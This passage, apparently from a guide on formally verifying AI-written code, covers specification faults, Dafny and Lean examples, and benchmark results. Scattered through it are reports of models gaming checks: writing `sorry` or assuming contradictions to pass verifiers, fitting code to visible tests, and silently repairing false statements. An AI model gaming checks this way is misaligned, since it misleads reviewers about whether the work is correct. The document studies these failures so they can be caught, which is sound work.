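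The line is short partly because `riemannZeta` stands for a chain of definitions elsewhere in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If those definitions were wrong, the 17 million lines would prove a fact about a different function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote the definitions and the statement. They also used the definitions to prove a known theorem about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions are right. They did all this before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit the proof.

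Somebody also had to confirm that the proof proved that statement. Sutherland, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), counted 175,187 modules (separate files of code) and five headline theorems. Volunteers put the statement in its own file, which relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Within a day, the communities certified both the statement and the proof.

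Few AI-written proofs get that much attention. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on many of those papers.

Miranda's argument works well for these two theorems, but they are unusually favourable cases. Mathematicians had studied the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years and agreed on what it meant, while the refund rule may have come out of a single meeting. A mathematician also wants only one statement proved, but a shop wants its software to do hundreds of things and avoid many others.

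### When the specification is as hard as the code

Miranda suspects that most of what people care about, even love, could be put into formal terms. *The Specification Spectrum* objects on practical grounds that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. If an AI writes the code, the thinking a programmer would have done while coding has to go into the specification.

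The refund contract has seven lines and still needs additions, while the earlier `may_pay` function has only nine. For a function that small, a reviewer might as well read the code. The contract becomes worth having when the code grows to 400 lines with retries and currency conversion, because the contract can stay nearly the same length.

The objection is much weaker against partial specifications. The blockchain's developers wrote one sentence about fees and left out the rest of the system's behaviour. De Moura's view that specifications are easier to write than programs holds for work such as compression or encryption, where complicated code has to meet a short definition, but not for the shop's refund page. The requirements for that page are the wording, the layout and many small decisions about what to show to whom. A formal description of it would be about as long as its code and just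 as likely to be wrong, and a person can check the page faster by looking at it. The shop should specify the rules that are shorter than the code that carries them out and unlikely to change every month, particularly those about money and permissions.

### Astrogator and readable queries

A specification is no use to people who can't read it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system for users who may not know how to program. It works with Ansible, a language that system administrators use to set up many computers at once. The user describes a task in English, then sees a precise version of the request in a query language that resembles English and uses the same concepts, such as files and packages. The user confirms that the query is what they meant, and a verifier checks the AI-written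 code against it.

Ansible code can be wrong in ways that a user is unlikely to spot. In one task, the AI had to set a variable called `key` in a file with one variable per line. Some of the generated programs searched for a line beginning with `key` instead of `key=`, so they could overwrite a variable called `keys`. A requirement to leave all other variables unchanged would expose the mistake, and a reviewer could read the requirement without understanding search patterns.

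Councilman and colleagues also describe what the query leaves out. Let U be the set of programs the user would accept, and S the set that satisfies the specification. If the specification correctly captures a good description, every program in U is also in S, but S is usually larger. For example, "Create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. The verifier can confirm that a program is in S, but nothing can directly test whether it is in U, because U exists only in the user's head. A program in S but not in U therefore passes the check and still does something the user didn't want.

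On 21 programming tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures don't measure how often a user would notice that a query was wrong, and the method depends on users noticing.

Astrogator also benefits from its narrow subject, because Ansible programs do a limited range of things and a query language can have a word for most of them. Councilman and colleagues doubt that their way of verifying programs would work for every language. A shop could still borrow the idea by defining a small vocabulary for its own rules, with terms such as "refund", "approval" and "manager", so that the person in charge of refunds could read lines 6 and 7 of the contract as a sentence.

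### Who should write it

The person who owns the requirement knows what it means but usually can't write Dafny or Lean, while an AI model can write both but has to infer the meaning. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* suggests two loops. In one, the agent drafts a specification and the person corrects it until it matches the intent. In the other, the agent revises its code until the verifier accepts that it meets the specification. The essayist could read SPARK but would have needed several hours to write the verified power function, which Claude wrote in about an hour with guidance.

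The person correcting a draft also has to watch for assumptions mixed in with the guarantees. When the essayist asked for a version of the power function that worked for any kind of multiplication, Claude's interface included three facts about multiplication that the verifier assumed without proof. They were reasonable and had `Axiom` in their names, but a hurried reader could mistake them for facts the verifier had proved.

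The manager responsible for refunds could state the rule for the refund function in plain words, with a few examples on either side of the limit. A model that won't write the code could then turn the rule into a contract and translate the contract back into English for the manager to approve. Using a separate model helps keep one misunderstanding from reaching both the contract and the code. The team should do this before anyone writes the code, because otherwise whoever drafts the contract may just describe what the code already does, including the 5,000-dollar limit. The coding agent shouldn't be able to edit the contract once the manager has approved it.

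Old code often has no specification and nobody left who remembers the requirements. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes making a model write down the invariants it assumes a program obeys, then running the program on many generated inputs to look for violations. When an input violates an invariant, either the code is wrong or the model guessed the wrong rule, and somebody who knows the business has to decide which. That person also has to check the invariants that no input violated, because if the code enforces the wrong limit, an invariant stating that limit will hold on every input.

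## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A wrong program can have a valid proof if its specification differs from what the manager wanted. Researchers call a specification vacuous when wrong programs satisfy it because it requires too little or applies only under conditions that can never occur.

### How a verified program can be wrong

The contract below is a careless version of the earlier one for refunds. It lets the function change the ledger but has no postcondition about what the ledger must then contain, and it no longer requires the manager's approval to belong to this refund. Dafny's verifier would accept the program underneath it:

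```
method PayRefund(r: Refund, approvals: set<Approval>, ledger: Ledger) returns (paid: bool)
  modifies ledger
  ensures paid && r.cents > 50000 ==>
    exists a :: a in approvals && a.byManager
{
  if r.cents > 50000 && !(exists a :: a in approvals && a.byManager) {
    return false;
  }
  ledger.payments := ledger.payments + [Payment(r.customer, r.cents)];
  return true;
}
```

Once a manager has approved a 600-dollar refund for one customer, this program will pay another customer 9,000 dollars. The proof still succeeds because the postcondition requires only that some manager's approval is on file.

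A weak postcondition is one of four common faults:

| Fault | Refund example | Why the proof still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | The contract lists the inputs and nothing else | There is nothing about refunds to prove |
| Weak postcondition | Any manager's approval will do | The wrong program meets the weaker condition |
| Impossible precondition | The amount must be over 50,000 cents and at most 500, because somebody mixed up cents and dollars | No refund qualifies, so the contract never requires anything of the program |
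| Model that doesn't match the code | Somebody copies the function into Lean and leaves out the gift-card branch | The proof is about the copy |

A weak statement can look almost the same as a strong one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. The second version swaps the order, so that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y. That is true of any function, because x can be the same point as y. The third omits the requirement that the set be non-empty, which makes it false. The swapped version is more dangerous than the false one, because nobody can prove the false one, but a proof of the swapped one would look like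 a success.

A team can look for these faults in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Look for functions with no contract, or with one that promises nothing.
2. Confirm that ordinary inputs meet each precondition.
3. Run the postcondition on right and wrong results.
4. Alter the program and see whether the proof fails.
5. If the proof is about a model of the code, run the model and the code on the same inputs.
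6. Have somebody else write a second specification, and compare the two.

### Looking for missing contracts

Vempaty and colleagues counted how often AI-written programs that pass a verifier have a meaningful contract. They had Claude Opus 4.7 use a method another team published in 2025, in which the model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They sorted the results into three levels. At the lowest, the verifier accepts the program. At the next, the program also has at least one postcondition. At the highest, a postcondition is bound to a stated specification, meaning it uses a condition or function defined in a separate specification file.

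| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted the program (share of attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| At least one postcondition (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Postcondition bound to the specification (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The columns are three collections of short Python tasks. In the binding test, a tool lists the names that the specification file defines, then searches the program's postconditions for them. The program passes if at least one of the names appears in a postcondition. The test takes under ten milliseconds for each part of a program.

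The gap between 99.1% and 1.9% is easy to overinterpret because the reproduced method never asked for bound contracts. Its example prompt had no postcondition, only test cases, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs, and the model followed that example. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that an unbound contract isn't always meaningless. A postcondition such as "the result is twice x" completely defines a doubling function, but it fails the binding test if the author wrote it directly into the program. The middle row is better evidence because it counts postconditions wherever they appear. About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition constraining their results, so passing verification was little evidence that they did their job.

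The binding test also accepts some bad contracts. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition is `MaxCorrect`. If the specification file defines `MaxCorrect` as "the result is zero or more", a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the verifier and the binding test.

Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, to measure what gets past both checks. VCG rejects any unbound contract and converts the verified programs to Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 converted programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak contracts are one likely cause, but errors in the conversion to Rust or in the tests could also produce failures, and the figures don't separate these causes. The team also checked the contracts of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests on the second benchmark. Only 535 (41%)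 had contracts that passed, so a working program is poor evidence that its contract is right.

A search for missing contracts should also catch those that are always true. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code in Lean, reports a case in which a model wrote `True` as the whole precondition, ignoring every limit in the task description. To check a postcondition, the team can have the verifier try to prove it without any information about the program. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition allows every possible result. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 7,081 AI-written contracts that Verus, a verifier for Rust, had accepted along with their programs. About 1.4% had a postcondition of this kind. The models had been told to write contracts for these small tasks, which suggests that asking for a contract usually produces one with some content.

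### Testing that inputs can meet the precondition

The verifier can also try to prove that no input meets the precondition. If it succeeds, the contract guarantees nothing. If it fails, a valid input may exist or the proof may be too hard to find, so the team should also supply an example. For the refund function, the example could be an approved refund of 600 dollars. The precondition that mixed up cents and dollars would reject this and every other example. The verifier would not warn about calls from the shop's website, because that code is unverified.

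Impossible preconditions seem to be rare when a model writes a contract for a reasonable task. Wang and colleagues found one in roughly a thousand accepted contracts. The risk is greater when a model has to translate a false statement. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) studied such translations in *FaithformBench*, using 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. They used an AI model to alter each step slightly so that it became false, then had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. A separate prover tried to prove or disprove each translation. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the meaning, which the paper calls silent correction.

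In one example, the original step said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, which is right because 9 × 5 = 45. The altered step had 51 instead of 45. The translator Kimina made x a real number in the original step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so anything follows from that condition, and Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 51.

All four specialised translators often corrected false steps silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also corrected false ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a translator to produce provable statements teaches it to repair mistakes. The general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps less often. The method counts only changes that turn a true statement false or a false one true.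 A translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score, so a good result doesn't mean the translations are faithful.

The same thing happens with real users. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean rejected the step as written, so the system revised the translation until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake.

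For the shop, the danger is that the policy contradicts itself or contains a mistake. Suppose the manager writes that refunds under 500 dollars need approval, and the model assumes the manager meant "over". The guess is probably right, but the model should tell the manager, because staff may be following the written version. The instructions should ask the model to report anything it changes and to leave a contradiction in place until somebody resolves it.

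One successful example shows that a precondition can be met, but the precondition could still exclude most real inputs. A refund precondition that requires payment by card would allow the 600-dollar example but leave every gift-card refund outside the contract. The team should try an example of each ordinary kind of input. State models need a similar test, because if no sequence of permitted moves leads to "paid", then "nobody gets paid twice" is true only because nobody can be paid at all.

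### Running the postcondition on right and wrong results

A postcondition should accept every right result and reject every wrong one. The team can test this without running the refund program at all, by writing down some situations and asking what the contract makes of them. In each of these, the program paid the refund:

| Situation | The contract should | The careless contract |
|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars, no approval | Accept | Accepts |
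| 9,000 dollars, a manager approved this refund | Accept | Accepts |
| 9,000 dollars, no approvals on file | Reject | Rejects |
| 9,000 dollars, a manager approved a different refund | Reject | Accepts |

The last row exposes the fault, but the third row doesn't, because a file with no approvals breaks two conditions and the careless contract still contains one of them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that each wrong case break a different condition. When they deleted the condition N > 0 from one contract, their test cases didn't detect the change, because every bad input also broke another condition.

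A postcondition is a logical statement that a computer can't always run. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built Post2Exe, which turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary program that checks whether a result satisfies it. They used it to test the reference contracts for 1,006 programming-contest problems against wrong results. They produced these by asking an AI model for plausible but flawed versions of each solution, making small automatic changes to the code, and directly altering some correct outputs. The typical problem had about 2,600 wrong results.

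This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in contracts that human experts had already reviewed. One belonged to a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and returns −1 twice if the number is missing. The contract didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least zero, so it accepted the answer "−9, −8". A reader would notice this gap only by imagining a result that no sensible program would return, so a machine that tries thousands of results does well here. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions. It can't handle some others, such as claims about infinitely many values, so people have to review these by hand.

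Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used a similar approach to test how well models write contracts from a description. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where competitors try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs. The researchers turned those attacks into test cases. They illustrate four kinds of fault with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list:

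- The precondition rejects lists with repeated numbers, which the task allows.
- The precondition accepts unsorted lists.
- The postcondition rejects −1, the right answer when the number is missing.
- The postcondition accepts the position of any copy of the number instead of the first.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are probably out of date. It is more useful to know how much the scores fell when the tests included inputs and results that a contract should reject. With only valid inputs and right results, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so nearly a fifth of its contracts passed those tests but accepted an invalid input or a wrong result. GPT-5.3-Codex also wrote wrong contracts for problems it could solve. Of the 187 problems where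 its contract was wrong and each input had only one right answer, it solved 153 in Python.

Even a large set of test cases can miss faults in a contract. Wang and colleagues made 943 deliberate changes to contracts, and their test cases detected 82% of them. The tests detected none of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter, because the existing program already met the stricter condition and produced no counterexample. An overly strict contract won't make the shop accept a wrong program, but it may later stop the shop from using a better one. The team should keep some of the cases hidden from the model that writes the contract. Otherwise the model can fit the contract to the cases, as the agents in SpecBench fitted their programs to the visible tests.

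### Altering the program to see whether the proof fails

The team can also keep the contract unchanged and deliberately introduce errors into the program. In the refund function, it might raise the limit from 500 dollars to 5,000, remove the approval check, or stop checking that the approval matches the refund's number. If the verifier still accepts the altered program, the contract doesn't cover the behavior that changed. With the careless contract, the first two changes would make the proof fail but the third would not, which shows the reviewer which condition is missing.

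This is like the earlier check, in which we deleted a line and reran the tests, except that here we rerun the proof. It needs no list of right and wrong results, and a tool can generate the changes. Wang and colleagues cite SpecSyn as a system that already uses altered programs to assess and strengthen contracts.

A damaged program that passes is more informative than one that fails. Verifiers often need hints from the author, such as loop invariants, and a change to the code can make a hint wrong. The proof then fails even if the damaged program still meets the contract, and the team may wrongly conclude that the contract forbids the change. When a failure matters, somebody should look for an input on which the damaged program breaks the contract. A reviewer also has to set aside programs that pass because the change didn't affect their behavior. For example, replacing "more than 50,000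 cents" with "at least 50,001 cents" changes nothing, because amounts are whole numbers of cents.

Altering the code can't reveal a requirement that the code never implemented. If nobody thought to stop the shop from paying the same refund twice, the code has no check for the tool to remove.

### Comparing a model with the code

Dafny, SPARK and Verus verify the program itself, so teams that use them can mostly skip this check. The check matters when somebody has described the program in another language and proved something about the description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that if an AI rewrites code in Lean, the result is the AI's interpretation of the code. The Lean version might omit an error path, and a proof about that version would still succeed.

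Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measured how well AI models describe eleven real systems, from simple locks in an operating system to software that keeps many computers in agreement. The models had to use TLA+, a language for state models like the one for refunds in the previous section. The benchmark scores each description in four stages:

1. Does it follow the rules of the language?
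2. Does it run without errors?
3. Does it agree with what the real system does?
4. Do the required invariants hold in it?

For the third stage, the researchers add logging to the real system, run it, and check whether the description permits the recorded steps. In the 2025 tests, models did well on a simple lock. On Etcd, a database that many cloud services use to coordinate their computers, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached this comparison when working directly from the source code. Its description matched just 8% of the kinds of action recorded.

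Newer models write TLA+ almost perfectly but still often describe the wrong system. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+?*, an article by the benchmark's developers, reports that leading models in 2026 averaged about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on invariants. Claude once wrote a polished description of Etcd that followed the appendix of the research paper behind Etcd's method and included little about Etcd itself. In a description of ZooKeeper, another coordination system, Claude Sonnet kept every vote a server had cast. The real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one, so the description could count votes that ZooKeeper had discarded, and anything proved about its elections might not hold for the real system.

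These scores are for models that work from a prompt with little help. Specula, an agent for this job, gets full marks on the current tasks. That is encouraging, but the team that built the test is also developing the agent, and a new system may be harder than the eleven Specula has worked on.

A simpler comparison is enough for a function like the refund code. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and investigating any difference. They prefer translating code with a tool that follows fixed rules to translating it with AI, because correcting one rule fixes the translation of every program that uses it.

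Both methods depend on what the team happens to run. If the generated refunds never include gift cards, a model without the gift-card branch will match the code every time. In one SysMoBench run, the recorded steps never used a particular kind of lock, so the comparison did not test that part of the description. Models also omit detail by design. A model that stores only the length of a log and its last entry can't reproduce a decision that depends on an entry in the middle. If the code has the wrong limit, an accurate model of it will have the same wrong limit.

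### Getting a second specification

To catch a misunderstanding, someone has to write the specification again from the requirement. The second author should see the manager's rule but not the first contract or the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) shows why the code should be hidden. When models wrote specifications for faulty programs, only about a quarter of the programs got a well-formed specification that matched the requirement. Among the specifications that would have let a faulty program pass, more repeated the program's mistake than were simply too weak. The same risk applies to VeriBench, a 2025 benchmark in which, according to Xie and colleagues, models turn Python files into verified Lean programs.

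A verifier can then compare the two contracts. They are equivalent if their preconditions imply each other and their postconditions do too. If the implication holds in only one direction, the reviewer can tell which contract is stricter. Any result that satisfies the original refund contract also satisfies the careless one, but some results satisfy only the careless one, so the reviewer knows that it is missing a requirement.

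When an AI-written contract disagrees with a reference contract, either one may be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared AI-written contracts with reference contracts from existing benchmarks. They examined 61 references that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that returns the smallest number in a list, didn't require the result to be in the list. All 11 accepted AI contracts for that task included this requirement, and after the researchers added it to the reference, ten of the 11 were equivalent to it.

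Some failed comparisons are also false alarms, because a verifier may fail to prove a true implication. Only 42% of the accepted contracts in that study passed the test for empty conditions, the test cases and the comparison with the reference. But for over half of the contracts that failed, the only evidence of a problem was a failed proof attempt, so the real share of bad contracts is uncertain, though the test cases alone rejected 24%. The study's models were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

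Clover extends the idea to the code and the written description. Stanford AI Lab's *Clover* explains the method, which treats the code, the contract and the description as three accounts of the same function and checks each pair in both directions:

| Start from | Produce | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Code and contract | A proof | The verifier checks that the code meets the contract |
| Contract | New code | Run the new and old code on the same tests |
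| Contract | New description | An AI model compares the two descriptions |
| Description | New contract | The verifier tries to prove the contracts equivalent |
| Code | New description | An AI model compares the two descriptions |
| Description | New code | Run the new and old code on the same tests |

Writing new code from the contract alone is a good way to expose a weak contract. Someone who had only the careless refund contract might well write code that accepts any manager's approval. The new and old code would then give different results on a test that supplies an approval for a different refund. This method only works if the new code behaves differently from the old, though. A model trained on many refund systems may add the missing condition even though the contract omits it, and the gap will stay hidden.

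The Clover evaluation used 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and three faulty ones. Clover accepted 45 of the correct versions when each check was run once and 52 when each was run ten times. It rejected every faulty version in both cases. The evaluation used GPT-4, so a current model should reject fewer correct programs. But Clover needs all three accounts of a program to be complete enough to determine every result, which is much harder for a refund policy than for sorting a list.

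It takes less work to skip the rebuilding and ask an AI judge whether the contract matches the description. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own contracts, and it approved 49 of 191 that their test cases had shown to be wrong. Judges can also reject correct specifications. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections, but not the other 13. Letting the agent see the compiler's error messages did the most to increase the number of translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones.

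Without any tools, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted 83%. Two other AI models reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real mistakes in only four, so the judge was apparently making most of the errors by then. However, they didn't review the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, one reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training.

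This would happen even if the judge were no worse than before. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good contracts and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 contracts are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only ten are bad, it rejects nine bad ones and 99 good ones, so 8% are correct. A team with a strong model should therefore ask the judge for an example that the contract handles wrongly, rather than send the contract back on a rejection alone.

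A second author, Clover and an AI judge all depend on the manager's written rule, so if the manager typed a limit of 5,000 dollars by mistake, none will catch it. The manager is more likely to notice the mistake in a list of concrete cases than in a formula, because a case like "4,000 dollars, no approval, paid" will look wrong to them.

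## Having the proof written and checked by machine

Once the manager has approved a contract, someone has to prove that the code meets it for every permitted refund. Experts used to write these proofs by hand, and few companies could afford to hire them. AI models can now write many of the proofs. A machine checks each proof, so the team doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it.

Dafny and Verus turn the program and its contract into logical conditions and pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean and Rocq, the author supplies a complete proof and the kernel checks every step.

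### How a solver checks a loop

The earlier `may_pay` function searches the list of approvals for one that a manager gave for this refund. Here is that search in Dafny:

```
method HasApproval(id: int, approvals: seq<Approval>) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> exists k :: 0 <= k < |approvals| && Matches(approvals[k], id)
{
  found := false;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |approvals|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |approvals|
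    invariant found <==> exists k :: 0 <= k < i && Matches(approvals[k], id)
  {
    if Matches(approvals[i], id) { found := true; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

`Matches` is true if a manager gave that approval for the refund with that number. `|approvals|` is the length of the list, and `<==>` means "exactly when". The postcondition requires `found` to be true exactly when some approval on the list matches.

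The verifier can't check this by following the loop to the end, because the list could have any length. It needs an invariant that holds after any number of repetitions. Here, `i` counts the approvals checked so far, and the second invariant is that `found` is true exactly when one of those matches. Suppose the program is looking for refund 40, and the list holds managers' approvals for refunds 12, 40 and 31:

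| Approvals checked (`i`) | `found` | Why the invariant holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | It has checked nothing, so nothing matches |
| 1 | false | Refund 12 doesn't match |
| 2 | true | Refund 40 matches |
| 3 | true | One of the three matches |

The solver treats the list, `i` and `found` as unknowns, so it can cover every list at once. It has to establish three things:

1. The invariants hold before the loop. At that point `i` is 0 and `found` is false, which is right because the program hasn't checked any approvals.
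2. Each repetition preserves them. The solver assumes that the invariants hold and that `i` is less than the length of the list, then works out what one repetition does. If the next approval matches, `found` becomes true, as it should. If it doesn't match, `found` keeps its old value, which is still right because the new approval hasn't added a match.
3. The invariants imply the postcondition after the loop. The loop stops only when `i` is no longer less than the length, and the first invariant prevents it from being greater. The two are therefore equal, so the approvals checked so far are the whole list.

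The solver also has to show that `approvals[i]` never reads past the end of the list, which follows from the first invariant and the loop's test. Finally, it has to show that the loop ends, which follows because the number of approvals left to check falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero. In verification tools, such a quantity is called a variant.

For each condition, the solver looks for values that would break it. If it proves that none exist, the condition holds. If it finds some, the programmer gets a possible counterexample. It can also run out of time without an answer. Dafny and Verus both normally use Z3, a solver that de Moura helped create before he started Lean.

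When another function calls `HasApproval`, the verifier uses its postcondition and does not examine the code inside. The verifier can therefore check a large program one function at a time, and a programmer can replace the search in `HasApproval` with a faster one without invalidating the proofs of the functions that call it.

Finding the invariants is often the hard part. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) gives the example of a program that takes two lists of numbers, each sorted in descending order. It finds the largest gap between a position in the first list and a later position in the second that holds a number at least as big. The program moves along both lists together and skips most pairs of positions. Its loop needs six invariants, including one that rules out a larger gap among the skipped pairs.

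### How a kernel checks an explicit proof

In Lean or Rocq, the author might write the same search as a function that looks at the first approval and then calls itself on the rest. The proof would use induction. First the author proves the function is correct for an empty list. Then they prove that if it is correct for some list, it is also correct for that list with one more approval at the front. Together these two steps cover every list, much as the first two steps of the loop proof cover every repetition.

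The author usually writes short commands called tactics, such as "use induction on the list" or "simplify both sides". Lean turns these into a detailed proof, and its kernel checks that each step follows the rules of Lean's logic.

An author can write `sorry` to leave a gap in an unfinished proof. Lean issues a warning but still processes the file, so the team's automatic checks have to reject any proof that depends on `sorry`.

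Dafny usually requires less writing, because the solver fills in most of the reasoning. But the team has to trust a large verifier and solver, and it normally gets no separate proof that another program can check. Several kernels can check the same Lean proof. Lean (2026) lists one in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean, and invites anybody to submit another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another.

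A team can prove a program in Rocq, then use a tool to translate the proved functions into an ordinary programming language and run them there. This translation is called extraction. The parts that read files or send messages usually stay in ordinary code, outside the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the mid-1990s for people who want to run a program from somebody they don't trust. The stranger has to supply a proof along with the program:

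1. The user publishes a safety rule, such as "read only the memory I give you".
2. The writer sends a program and a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The user's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the program. If not, it refuses.

The third step protects against tampering. If somebody alters the program in transit, the computer derives a different condition, and the old proof is valid for that condition only if the altered program is still safe.

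Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel and select network messages. Linux now uses eBPF for the same job, and the eBPF verifier must determine why a program is safe. With proof-carrying code, the program's writer does that reasoning, so the checker can be much simpler, which leaves less room for bugs like those in the eBPF verifier.

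Producing the proofs was the main obstacle, and AI models make that easier. In 2024 Parnian Kamran, Premkumar Devanbu and Caleb Stanford adapted the idea to code completion, in which a model fills in the next part of a program as somebody types. The company that runs the model has to send a proof with each completion, and the programmer's computer checks the proof.

Most programmers wouldn't write a contract for every completion. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford therefore had a tool attach preconditions to dangerous functions, such as those that open files. If a completion calls one of these functions, the model has to prove that the precondition holds. Their Dafny prototype blocked path traversal, an attack in which a file name containing `../` leads out of the permitted folder. They reported a single case study of one kind of flaw, so we can't infer from it how often a model could supply the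 proofs in ordinary work.

The refund shop could use the same method by attaching the approval rule to the function that sends money to the bank. Any AI-written code that calls this function, including a new gift-card branch, would need a proof that the refund either is 500 dollars or less or has a manager's approval. The reviewer would read the rule only once.

### How often models succeed when they are given the contract

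*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) is the first large test of how well models write a program and its proof from a formal specification, which the paper calls "vericoding". A tool looked for known ways of cheating, such as `sorry`, and the verifier then checked the program. After a failure, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

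The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in English made no significant difference. When models only had to add the proof to a finished Dafny program, they succeeded 96% of the time, up from 68% about a year earlier.

The percentages for the three languages are based on different sets of tasks. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the quality checks, 4,006 came from a collection that supplied no tasks for Dafny or Verus. The benchmark deliberately includes some incomplete or contradictory specifications, on the grounds that repairing them is part of the job. A few specifications allowed trivial solutions.

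*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using equivalent contracts in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. These algorithms are harder to prove correct than most of the earlier tasks, because the proof often has to cover a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for example, proving that one rearrangement keeps the items in order is fairly easy, but proving that the whole tree stays balanced after an insertion is much harder.

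Zhao, Yang and colleagues also had an AI judge check whether each verified program used the algorithm in the description. The counts below are out of 77:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: passed the verifier | 43 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: also passed the judge | 31 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: passed the verifier | 38 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: also passed the judge | 33 | 9 | 9 |

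Gemini had 15 rounds to repair its work and GPT-5.3 Codex had eight, so the table doesn't show which model was better. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over its 15 rounds of repair.

Some programs failed the judge because the model had cheated, for example by writing `sorry` in place of a proof or by telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others failed because the model had proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, it wrote union-find, which tracks which items belong to the same group, without path compression, a shortcut that speeds up later searches.

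The cheats contain no valid proof, and an automatic check can catch many of them. The simpler union-find is a very different problem, because it may well return the right answer every time, only more slowly, and the contract allows that.

The language also affected where the models got stuck. In Dafny they could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus they often failed to produce code the tool could read, because they also had to follow Rust's strict rules about memory. In Lean they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes cited theorems that don't exist.

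Both benchmarks supply the contract, so neither tests whether a model understands what somebody wants. The results also depend on the quality of the contracts. Expert review missed gaps in the VeriContest contracts, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues relied mainly on expert review too. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved that each part of the contract could be satisfied and that removing any part would let an unwanted program satisfy the rest.

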